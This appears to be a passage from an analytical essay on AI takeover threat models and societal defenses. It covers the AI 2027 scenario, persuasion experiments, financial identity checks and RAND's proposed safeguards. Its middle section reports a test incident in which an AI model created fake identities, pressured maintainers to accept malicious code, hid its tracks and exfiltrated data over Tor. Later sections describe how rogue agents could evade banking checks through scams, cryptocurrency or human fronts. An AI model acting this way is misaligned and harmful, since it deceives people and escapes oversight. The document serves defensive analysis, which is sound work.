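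| 2029 | One successor system for the US and China | Both governments | Hardly, because the machines would win a fight |
| Early 2030 | Land in areas where people live | Governments it has already captured | Refusal would change little |
| Mid-2030 | Release of a dozen biological weapons | Nobody | No |

The takeover in AI 2027 doesn't depend on hypnotic persuasion. Agent-5 lobbies, trades favors and gives excellent advice, and AI 2027 says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 considers an overt coup in December 2027 but holds back because people could probably still shut it down. AI 2027 describes that month as probably the last in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control.

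But the AI still depends on people throughout 2028. Workers build its factories by following instructions from their phones and augmented-reality glasses, and investors put in trillions of dollars. The buildup would stop if they all refused to take part. They continue because the pay is good and the officials who might intervene rely on the AI for advice. People therefore lose the will to refuse about a year before the AI can do without them. Even if a decision chokepoint formally existed in 2028, the people staffing it would probably approve everything.

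By the time the AI releases its pathogens, it already controls a robot economy and has drones to kill the survivors, so even good biosecurity, such as air filters, would leave it with other weapons. Most of the opportunities to prevent the takeover come two or three years earlier, in committee meetings.

AI 2027 is weak evidence about probabilities. It compares its task to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. In the story, winning people's trust was easier and safer for Agent-5 than attacking early, but the story doesn't show that it was necessary. If people had withheld that trust, Agent-5 might have tried something else.

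### What recent systems can do

Kraus mentions that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, when its training ends. That skill doesn't directly carry over to running a laboratory. Mathematics and code suit AI because a computer can check a proof or run a program in moments, and the system can then try again. A biologist may have to wait weeks for a result, and a failed experiment uses up materials.

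Robots are less of an obstacle than they may seem. Students have built remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. But a person steers them, and a few such robots are far fewer than the millions in AI 2027. Success in mathematics should therefore raise our estimate of what an AI could design or hack more than our estimate of what it could manufacture without help.

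The clearest recent case of an AI trying both routes came from a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the test 122 times with seven models. It left internet access on and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

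In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The code needed a maintainer's approval, so the model researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files in the hope that they, or their AI coding tools, would run them.

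The model deceived people without being told to, because a person had to accept its code before it could enter the project. This is how a two-stage plan works, but here the social stage failed when a maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected another file opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

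The agents did better at avoiding notice. The activity began on July 25, and AISI discovered it on July 28, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI shut down all the runs within an hour. By then, one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents had found and used accounts it left behind.

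The model was pursuing the task it had been given, not attempting a takeover, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led it to believe there was no legitimate solution. It may also have thought the people were part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to examine that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

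Anthropic found similar recklessness in another incident, in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. These cases show that current models will sometimes use technical or social means if a task seems to call for them. We can't tell from them how often a model would do so in ordinary use, or how well a much more capable model would fool a suspicious maintainer.

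### How much weight each route deserves

The case that an AI could take over with no human help is fairly weak if the AI arrives before capable robots are common. Starting from stolen computers, it would have to obtain a working weapon and then keep its own power on without anyone's cooperation. The case is much stronger if the AI needs help from only a few people, most of whom think they are doing an ordinary job. Winning the trust of a whole government would make every step easier, but it might not be necessary.

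The case where an AI needs human help might deserve roughly 70% of the weight, and the case where it can choose any route 30%. The evidence doesn't determine these figures, and the 30% is mostly an allowance for hacking, biology and strategies that nobody has thought of. With these weights, the invented probabilities in the earlier tables for an AI that always attempts takeover give a risk of 0.39 with no defenses, 0.22 with societal defenses alone, 0.26 with technical defenses alone and 0.09 with both.

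The free-choice case contributes less than half of the risk when there are no defenses, but about two-thirds of the remaining risk when both kinds of defense are in place. A society that is already hard to fool should therefore worry more about the bypass argument than one that isn't. Reversing the weights, so that the free-choice case gets 70%, raises the combined benefit of the two kinds of defense from 0.30 to 0.36, so people who disagree about the likely route can still agree on building both.

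The weight given to each route should also change as the technology develops. The engineering route would become more plausible if laboratories could run for months without staff, robots could repair one another, or a highly capable model could run on a single chip. Any of these would matter much more than another AI gold medal in a mathematics competition.

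## What do stronger institutions and epistemic security buy?

In the earlier tables, we assumed that societal defenses cut an AI's chance of succeeding by the social route from 0.6 to 0.2. Nobody has measured the real figures, but we can look at how institutions and epistemic security would make it harder for an AI to get people's help, and at how good AI systems already are at getting it.

### Making power hard to capture

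Even with a president on its side, an AI needs many other people to cooperate before it has lasting control. Courts can strike down an unlawful order, legislatures can refuse to pay for it, and auditors can notice missing money or equipment. In a divided command structure, no single officer controls all the armed forces, so an order to use them against a parliament must go through several people who could refuse.

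How much this helps depends on how many people the AI needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has an independent 30% chance of winning over each official. If it needs a majority of a nine-member court, its chance falls to about 10%. If it needs the president, the head of the army and the chief justice, its chance is below 3%.

Now suppose the AI is more persuasive and has a 60% chance of persuading each official. Requiring all three leaders to agree still helps, because the AI persuades all three only 22% of the time. But its chance of winning a majority of the court is now 73%, which is higher than its chance with a single judge. A majority vote amplifies the way most members lean, so a large committee is a safeguard only while most of its members would resist, which epistemic security can help them do.

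These figures also hold only if each official decides independently. If all nine judges relied on the same AI model for legal research, capturing the court might be no harder than capturing one judge. A ministry and its auditors should therefore take advice from different AI systems, and should make some decisions without any AI advice.

### Making deception harder

Provenance tools attach a digital signature to a photo, video or document, so anyone can check who produced it and whether someone has altered it since. They could protect a colonel who receives a fake video of the defense minister ordering troops into the capital. They don't help with a genuine message that contains a misleading argument.

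Independent media make it harder to deceive a whole population, because an AI would have to fool or take over many newsrooms, any of which could expose it. Trusted analysts, such as intelligence services and statistical offices, matter more when the targets are a few leaders acting on briefings that the public never sees. In both cases, the protection comes from people with the time, skill and independence to check a claim before others act on it.

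### How persuasive are AI systems already?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 British political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

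At the same time, Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* a study of elections. Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), but the pro-Harris model still moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, puts that at roughly four times the effect of traditional ads tested in the previous two presidential elections. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and they shrank greatly when the researchers prevented the model from using facts.

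*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, which neither of those studies did. It recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still changed people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

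| Experiment | Participants | Average shift right after the conversation | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| British policy issues (*Science*, 2025) | 76,977 | About 9 points, or an estimated 16 with the most persuasive settings | 36–42% of the effect after one month, for one model |
| Elections (*Nature*, 2025) | 2,306 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | 1.5–3.9 points among opposing voters in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third of the US effect after one month |
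| AI against human persuaders (2026) | 6,923, of whom 2,782 answered the follow-up on attitudes | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 points for AI after 5–10 months, no detectable effect for humans |

The debaters lost mainly because the AI could say more. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while they took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

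In an earlier study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that neither personalized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the *Science* experiments, personalization also added little, but conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message. The result on conversation is more convincing because it comes from a much larger sample.

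### From survey answers to a general's orders

Moving a stranger's rating by 13 points is very different from getting a general to send tanks against a parliament. The researchers paid their participants, who heard only one side and risked nothing by changing their minds. A general would risk prison, and could take a few days to consult lawyers and colleagues.

Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change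 opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign.

Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. If the same is true of more serious acts, an AI looking for military help could find a general who already despised the government and give him a plan and a date, without having to convert a loyal one. Keeping officers well informed would do little to prevent that, though a divided command would still limit what he could do. However, signing a petition takes little effort, so the finding may not carry over to treason.

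The effects also faded. In the contest with human persuaders, AI raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later the effect on a new donation decision was undetectable. An AI whose plot relies on a minister staying persuaded would need to keep persuading the minister.

An AI adviser could do that. The experiments mostly tested short conversations with strangers, whereas an adviser might talk to a minister every day for years and build up a record of being right. Researchers do not yet know whether repeated conversations make the effect last or grow. The experiments could therefore understate the danger from an AI that runs a minister's office, while overstating it for a chatbot the minister talks to only once.

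The experiments comparing AI with champion debaters suggest some practical precautions. A minister who reads one-page memos, and gives staff a week to check them, removes much of the speed and volume that gave the AI its edge over the debaters. The AI might still argue as well as a champion debater, so staff have to check its claims carefully. They can't rely on instinct, because participants' sense in the experiments that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. Labels may not help much either, since earlier research found that marking a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive.

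### Would slightly superhuman persuasion be enough?

Some people who worry about takeover think an AI wouldn't need anything like mind control. Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler gained control of major states with human abilities. An AI only slightly better at politics could perhaps do the same through a human proxy. It could back hundreds of ambitious people at once, drop the ones who failed and wait years for a war or economic crisis to give the others an opening.

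The leaders of an AI company would be especially valuable proxies. Huge numbers of people talk to the company's models, which also write software used throughout the economy. An AI that had the leaders' trust might gain access to other organizations' systems without persuading anyone else.

Election results suggest that an AI would need a human front, because voters seem much more willing to elect people who use AI than to elect an AI. *Synthetic political actors*, a 2026 study of AI-driven candidates and parties, lists several campaigns that openly offered voters government by AI. One, a Japanese project called AI Mayor, won 2,761 votes in a Tokyo governor's race, and another, AI Steve, came last of eight with 179. But Team Mirai, a party that grew out of a human candidate's campaign for digital democracy, won 11 seats in Japan's House of Representatives in 2026.

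One objection is that the argument is based only on winners. Many people with talent and ambition similar to Lenin's failed, so the winners may have been lucky. The AI is supposed to solve this problem by backing many proxies. If each of 200 proxies had an independent 1% chance of gaining power, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. But if each also had a 2% chance of exposing the plan, the chance that it stayed secret would be about 2%. The AI would have to make its support look like ordinary lobbying, so that exposing one proxy revealed little about the others.

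Critics also point out that societies, unlike hacked computers, react. Rivals, journalists and police notice when an unknown politician rises unusually fast, and other people would have persuasive AI as well. This reaction takes time, however, and works best where the press is free and the police don't answer to the politician.

Another objection is that humans evolved to persuade each other and to resist persuasion, so AI may surpass us at mathematics long before it surpasses us at politics. Political strategies, like laboratory experiments, also give slow feedback. The contest with the debaters weakens this objection, because AI already beats experts in text conversations. But the AI won by making more claims, and Lenin didn't build a party that would follow him through a civil war that way.

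Even if an AI installed a dictator, it might still depend on the people it had subdued to keep it running. Defenders of the argument reply that the AI could end this dependence by using the government to convince everyone that AI was safe and to order the rapid construction of robots, much as Stalin could order the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb.

The argument makes it plausible that an AI could take over a fragile country during a crisis without extraordinary powers of persuasion, but it gives less reason to think that the method would be fast or reliable. An AI could pick the most fragile country in the world, but that country may have few advanced chips, laboratories or factories. This suggests that strengthening courts, auditors, the free press and the boards of AI companies would help most in countries that do have these resources.

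### Protecting the people who decide

Buterin proposes a more direct defense against persuasion in *My response to AI 2027*. Each person would have a loyal AI running on their own device that warned them about manipulation. A highly persuasive AI would then have to persuade a human who was helped by a slightly less capable AI. He cites a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone as an early example. He also wants people to get their information from more varied sources, and welcomes the fragmentation of the internet since Twitter's heyday, though the process is chaotic.

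Automated fact-checking is already fairly good. In the *Science* experiments, an AI with web search rated the accuracy of claims much as professional fact-checkers did, with a correlation of 0.84. A personal assistant with that ability could have flagged many of the inaccurate claims, which made up almost 30% of claims in the most persuasive settings.

However, catching lies might not make an AI much less persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more convincing. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were true, and accurate claims can still mislead by omission. A useful assistant would have to supply the missing facts and the best opposing argument. It might also have to tell its user to stop reading and ask a colleague. None of these experiments gave participants such an assistant, so how much it would help is unknown.

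Getting everyone to use one would be slow. Buterin argues that if the important decisions all happen within a single election cycle, as they do in AI 2027, it may be enough to protect only the people who make them directly: politicians, civil servants, programmers and some others in companies. He doesn't give a number, but in one country, the cabinet, the legislature, senior officers, judges and officials, and key staff at the main AI companies might add up to a few thousand people.

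A few thousand people is a small enough group to train, equip and support individually. But an AI could approach their aides, donors and families, and over several elections it could influence who gets the jobs. The AI assistants could also become a route to capturing the people they serve, especially if all the assistants came from one company. And an officer who already wants a coup would turn his assistant off.

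### Where these defenses keep their value

Even if the skeptics are right that a superintelligence could ignore politics entirely, institutions and epistemic security would still protect against some other ways of losing control.

One is a coup by people who control AI. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. AI systems that obeyed a single leader could remove this check. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the resulting danger that a small group could use AI to seize power.

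Ordinary constitutional safeguards are well suited to preventing a coup by people using AI, if governments extend those safeguards to AI systems. A legislature could prohibit any one person from having sole control of military AI, and independent auditors could inspect the systems for hidden loyalties. The plotters are human, so courts can jail them and colleagues can report them. Technical defenses offer less protection, because the plotters may be the ones who run the data centers.

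Preventing such coups would probably also make an AI takeover less likely. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily use other humans to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. The commenter allowed that if an AI took over a country and handed it to the plotters, this would be evidence that alignment was working, but a society would have to lose its freedom to get that evidence.

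Kulveit and colleagues describe another danger, in which no person or AI needs to plan a takeover. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and workers. States that live off oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, many more states could become less responsive to their citizens. Companies and armies that kept humans in charge would lose out to those that didn't. Elections might continue, while AI systems drafted the laws and advised politicians on how to vote.

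Stronger institutions can't divert this kind of takeover to the engineering route, because nobody is choosing a route. Clean air and secure software would hardly slow it down. A law that kept humans in the army and the courts might slow it more, because those people could refuse orders. But such a law would become more expensive as AI improved, and companies that profited from automation could spend some of their profits lobbying against it. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

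*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose power. A society in which millions of people were losing their jobs and influence might instead elect a government that restricted AI, or become too unstable to keep building it. Strong institutions would make the first outcome more likely, because voters could act before they lost their leverage.

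Societal defenses are also valuable against AIs that are too weak to manage without human allies. Persuasion doesn't require a frontier model. In the *Science* experiments, researchers made a small open model more persuasive by generating at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sending the one that another model predicted would persuade best. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of the far larger GPT-4o. A system like that might be good at persuading people but very bad at designing a pathogen. If a suspicious clerk or software maintainer stops it, people also get a warning before more capable systems arrive.

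### What they do not stop

Institutions and epistemic security can't stop a released pathogen or a break-in through a software flaw. Courts and elections also take months or years, which is too slow if an AI can act in days.

People who help an AI for a bribe or a delivery fee don't need to hold any false belief, so better information does little to stop them. Someone who gives in to blackmail may also be well informed.

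An AI that gives honest, excellent advice until it no longer needs anyone's approval is even harder to guard against. Its claims would pass every check, because it would be deceiving people about what it plans to do later. Officials would have good evidence for trusting it, and the best-informed might trust it most. A rule that no AI system may hold certain powers, however good its record, would give more protection than better fact-checking. But officials would lose some useful advice and speed, probably for years, with no visible sign that the rule was worthwhile.

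Governments can't yet tell how much protection their spending provides. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for measuring how well a country could withstand AI risks and tests it on Australia. The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, but not persuasion. Even for the attacks it covers, it was difficult to judge whether Australia was resilient enough, because there was no agreed standard and there were no comparable scores for other countries. A government that doubled its spending on courts, auditors and public media could not tell whether it had cut an AI's chance of success from, say, 0.6 to 0.2 or only to 0.55.

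## What do financial identity checks buy?

An AI that hires or bribes people has to pay them, and most money moves through banks and payment firms that must identify their customers. A good check can therefore block help even from people who know they are working for an AI.

### How a check works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the global standards against money laundering. National laws then apply them to banks, payment firms, cryptocurrency exchanges and some other businesses, including casinos and law firms. A check usually goes as follows:

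1. The bank collects the customer's name, date of birth and address, and compares them with a passport or another independent source. Online, it often also compares the passport photo with live video of the customer's face.
2. If the customer is a company, the bank asks for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. In many countries this means anyone with about a quarter of the shares or more, even if they hold them through other companies.
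3. Once the account is open, software looks for payments that don't fit the customer. FATF's *Horizon Scan* on AI and deepfakes (2025) lists warning signs such as withdrawals immediately after deposits and several customers using the same device.
4. If the bank's staff can't explain a payment, they report it to the country's financial intelligence unit, a government office that compares reports from many firms and passes cases to the police.

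Monitoring can expose a customer who got through the identity check. In a case FATF describes, a bank noticed odd payments by a company and asked for photographs of its premises. The bank's software found that the background of the photographs closely resembled a forged document from another customer, whom the bank already considered high-risk.

Payment monitoring produces many false alarms. Suppose a bank has 10 million customers, ten of them fronts for an AI, and its software flags 90% of the fronts and 1% of everyone else. Staff would have to sort through about 100,000 innocent customers to find nine fronts. So payment records are probably more useful for tracing a plan after someone has found another clue than for discovering it.

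### Money on both routes

An AI has no legal identity, so it would run into these checks whenever it tried to pay for something through the banking system.

| Purchase | Use on the social route | Use on the engineering route | Who might check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank account | Collecting and handing out money | Saving for equipment | The bank |
| Rented servers | Running thousands of persuasive chatbots | Running copies of itself | The payment firm, and some cloud companies |
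| Workers | Bribing officials, hiring lobbyists | Hiring couriers and technicians | The banks that send and receive the wages |
| Equipment | Phones and offices for a front group | Laboratory machines, chips, robots | The seller's bank, and some sellers, such as DNA makers |

Identity checks are rules that institutions enforce, so people usually think of them as a societal defense. They can also slow an engineering plan that has to buy things, because money is an input to both routes.

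This overlap makes even a modest check valuable. Suppose that, in the earlier free-choice model, identity checks cut the AI's chance of success by a fifth on both routes, from 0.6 to 0.48 on the social route and from 0.5 to 0.40 on the engineering route. The risk would fall by 0.12, more than the 0.10 reduction from the much stronger societal defenses that blocked only the social route.

The overlap also means that one failed check reopens both routes, because a front company with a respectable bank account can pay bribes and buy laboratory machines.

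Identity checks slow a plan more when it requires more purchases. Suppose each payment has a one in 200 chance of leading investigators to the AI. A plan that needs 20 payments would escape notice about 90% of the time, while one that needs 200 would escape about 37% of the time. Checks should therefore do more against a secret robot factory than against a small laboratory, and nothing against an AI that steals all the computing power it needs.

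### Can AI agents earn money and pass the checks?

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tests skills that an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 evaluations cover tasks such as passing a customer check at a financial service and buying computing power from a cloud company. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded a 60% success rate.

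When the institute compared the five best models later in 2025, the models did best at the early steps, getting money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. If that pattern holds outside the tests, identity checks defend against one of the steps that AI systems will master first.

But the tests are simplified, and the AI Security Institute warns that success in them doesn't guarantee success in the real world. A real bank can also monitor an account for months after it opens. These differences may explain why, despite the high scores, Bengio and colleagues still found models unreliable at passing cloud companies' identity checks in early 2026. The fake identities that Mythos 5 created that July don't contradict this finding, because they were online personas, which don't require a passport.

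There is less evidence on whether AI agents can earn money. To support itself, an agent would need enough expected income to cover its model calls, tools, servers and transaction fees, plus the cost of failed attempts. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that agents could do this for long. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design, leading agents completed about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. That score is from 2025 and probably understates what current agents could earn.

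An agent can break even without being good at skilled work such as architecture. Qu and colleagues cite one that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that, according to its developer, costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week without a break. An agent with that income and those costs would cover its expenses, but the remaining $32 or so would be far too little to buy a laboratory.

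Crime might earn rogue agents much more. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had expected such agents to have trouble earning money and getting chips without a legal identity. In a November 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", which Longterm Wiki reproduces, they said they had come to think that neither problem would be decisive. Agents would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market in business email scams, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier and requests a payment. They could then buy chips from ordinary retailers or through shell companies. The researchers disagreed about whether barely capable agents would reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent.

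METR's figure is an estimate of the market's size and doesn't show whether an AI could win a share of it. A scammer also has to collect the money, and a stolen bank transfer has to go to an account that somebody opened. But human scammers manage this every day, and an AI could use the same methods.

### Four ways around

Cryptocurrency is the most obvious way around identity checks. Whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls the money in it, so an AI can have a wallet without a legal identity. Some companies that sell computing power or access to AI models already accept cryptocurrency. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) identifies payments between wallets that no company manages as a particular concern, because they involve no intermediary with a duty to check identities.

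Stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, usually against the dollar, make such payments more practical. By mid-2025 there were more than 250 stablecoins, together worth over $300 billion. Starr (2026) reported that they accounted for 84% of illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2025. This figure shows that criminals prefer stablecoins to other cryptocurrencies, but it doesn't measure how much stablecoin use is criminal.

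Criminals have traditionally faced an identity check when they exchanged cryptocurrency for ordinary money. FATF found cases in which they skipped that step and bought prohibited goods directly with stablecoins, but it had too little data to tell how common this is. Nobody can switch off a cryptocurrency wallet, as Qu and colleagues emphasize, but the company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze the coins inside if someone first works out which wallet to freeze. Some countries require issuers to build in such controls.

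Criminals can also use stolen identities to pass the checks. FATF reports that they have opened bank accounts with identities that mix victims' details with their own, and have used deepfakes to get past facial recognition. Banks are responding with stricter tests that a live person is present, in what one country's authorities called a technological arms race. An AI could also trick someone who already has an account instead of opening one itself. In one case, criminals impersonated senior executives on a video call and got a company's chief financial officer to transfer $25 million. Checking the officer's identity would not have stopped the transfer, because the officer really was who they claimed to be.

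A willing human front is harder still to detect, because the face and the passport are both real. FATF describes a laundering scheme in which AI agents move millions of dollars a month through hundreds of accounts that other people opened. Asking about beneficial owners doesn't help much either. The question rests on the assumption that a human ultimately controls the company, but a front who owns all the shares can truthfully give his own name while taking every instruction from an AI.

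Hiring such people is getting easier. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* describes RentAHuman, a service that lets AI agents pay people to deliver items, photograph places or attend meetings. The article discusses work by Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp on the legal consequences. The English law doctrine of innocent agency covers cases where someone commits a crime through a person who doesn't know what is going on. If an AI splits a crime into harmless-looking errands, it may be that no worker knowingly did anything wrong and no human planned the whole crime.

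An AI that already works inside a company with a budget doesn't need any of these tricks. The company passed its checks years ago, its suppliers know it, and an order for chips or laboratory equipment may look like its other orders. Companies are starting to give AI agents this kind of access. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed connectors that let agents use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let agents carry out transactions such as asset transfers, rather than only read or analyze data. The company's bank would see an authorized payment from a customer in good standing, so any safeguard would have to come from the company's own spending limits and approvals.

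### Identity for agents, and proof of being human

Some researchers want each AI agent to have its own digital ID, naming the person or company responsible for it. A bank or shop could check the ID before doing business with the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) found more agreement on this approach than on other infrastructure for agents. Developers are also working on shared standards for payments by agents. But compliance is uneven, and some popular agents ignore the files in which websites state what automated visitors may do.

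A rogue AI would not apply for a credential, so a credential system would hinder it only if most services turned away agents without one. Even then, the AI could pretend to be a person. Qu and colleagues therefore also suggest checks that separate humans from machines in sensitive settings, and closer monitoring of agents that rent unusual amounts of computing power. They also consider giving agents limited legal status, so that a court could fine them or freeze their funds, but warn that developers might use that status to escape liability.

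A personhood credential would make it harder for an AI to pose as a human. It would prove that its holder is a real person, ideally without revealing who, and each person could have only one credential. People could still sell or lend theirs, so an AI could still act through someone willing to help. But to open 1,000 accounts, it would need 1,000 people, any of whom might reveal the arrangement.

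The issuer would have to make sure that nobody enrolled twice, which probably means collecting government documents or biometric data such as iris scans. Anyone who stole the scans could do lasting harm, because people can't change their irises. A badly designed credential would also let companies or governments track a person from site to site. People without identity documents or a smartphone could lose access to services they use now, and those who distrust the issuer might have to hand over their personal data or lose their bank account.

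Banks' ordinary identity checks already shut some people out. According to *FATF'S 2025 Guidance*, an article on compliance, FATF told firms in June 2025 to match their checks to the risk, partly to make banking more accessible. A basic account with a low spending limit is a sensible compromise, because a refugee could use one to buy food, while an AI would need a great many to equip a laboratory.

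### Where the checks stop mattering

Identity checks probably work best against an AI that has escaped from its developer with little money and no human allies. It would face them almost as soon as it tried to buy anything, and would have to steal, stick to sellers who take cryptocurrency, or find someone to act as a front. Each option takes time or risks exposure. It seems plausible that the checks would cut such an AI's chance of success by a fifth, though nobody has measured the effect.

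Once an AI has a few people willing to open accounts for it, the identity check at account opening does very little. Monitoring and reports can still catch the AI, especially if it needs expensive or unusual equipment. The checks do almost nothing against an AI that people have put in charge of a company's purchasing, or one that a government trusts. In the AI 2027 scenario, investors openly fund Agent-5's robots with trillions of dollars, and no bank would have a reason to stop them.

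The checks also matter less as a takeover plan advances. Freezing a laboratory's account does not stop a pathogen the lab has already released, and an AI with its own factories and power stations no longer has to pay anyone.

The large purchases in an engineering plan would mostly go through companies, so governments would probably gain more from finding out who really gives a new company its instructions than from making it harder for ordinary people to open an account. Checking companies this way would also shut fewer people out of banking.

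## If technical routes are closed, can human decision chokepoints hold?

A decision chokepoint stops an AI only if the AI can't bypass the people who approve the step. A bank may require two managers to sign off on every large payment, but an AI that can edit the bank's ledger doesn't need their approval. Human approval is therefore most valuable where technical defenses have already closed the routes around it.

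### The RAND proposal

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose closing those other ways deliberately, by building security on things that no amount of intelligence can do. An AI would then have to fall back on methods that might fail, such as persuading someone to let it in, and a person who refuses may raise the alarm. The researchers describe people as "side channels", meaning ways of getting past a security protocol without breaking it.

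In terms of the earlier models, this would replace the AI's free choice between routes with a two-stage plan, because the AI could no longer do anything drastic without human help. Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer the idea as a hypothesis for engineers to test and don't claim that any defense would be perfect.

Gruetzemacher traces the idea to *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, also of RAND, on the fundamental limits of AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists such limits. No signal travels faster than light. Measurements have finite precision, so even a superintelligence can't predict everything. Some problems seem to need so many steps that no computer could finish them.

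Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At room temperature, an ordinary computer that counted through every possible 256-bit key would need at least 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, which is more than 10²² years of the Sun's entire output. But this only rules out trying the keys one by one, and a mathematical shortcut could avoid most of that work.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate the approach with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. Alice and Bob add defenses as AIvan's assumed abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics.

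| Layer | What it denies AIvan | What it relies on | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys kept offline | Copying keys from a networked computer | Physical separation | Someone carries an infected device inside |
| Faraday shielding (a conducting enclosure) | Picking up radio signals that equipment leaks | The physics of conductors | Someone leaves the door open or carries data out |
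| Post-quantum algorithms | Breaking the encryption with a quantum computer | Mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard | Somebody finds a better method |
| A one-time pad made from true randomness | Breaking the encryption by any calculation at all | Information theory | AIvan gets a copy of the pad, or persuades Alice or Bob |

A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which Alice and Bob use once and then destroy. Suppose AIvan intercepts six scrambled letters. One possible key turns them into "attack" and another into "defend". Since every key is equally likely, AIvan learns nothing from the letters about which message Alice sent, however powerful its computers are.

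The drawback is that Alice has to get the pad to Bob safely beforehand. That is too much trouble for most internet traffic but manageable for a few vital links. The Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in 1963, used one-time pads.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that AIvan can still ask Bob to read the message aloud. Each layer is supposed to make AIvan use more time, computing or energy and to make detection more likely, so that people have a chance to respond.

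The example is about keeping a secret, whereas a chokepoint has to make sure that an order is genuine. The two problems overlap because machines often use cryptography to check who sent an order. If an AI could forge the signatures of five approvers, it wouldn't need to persuade them.

### How safe is the mathematics?

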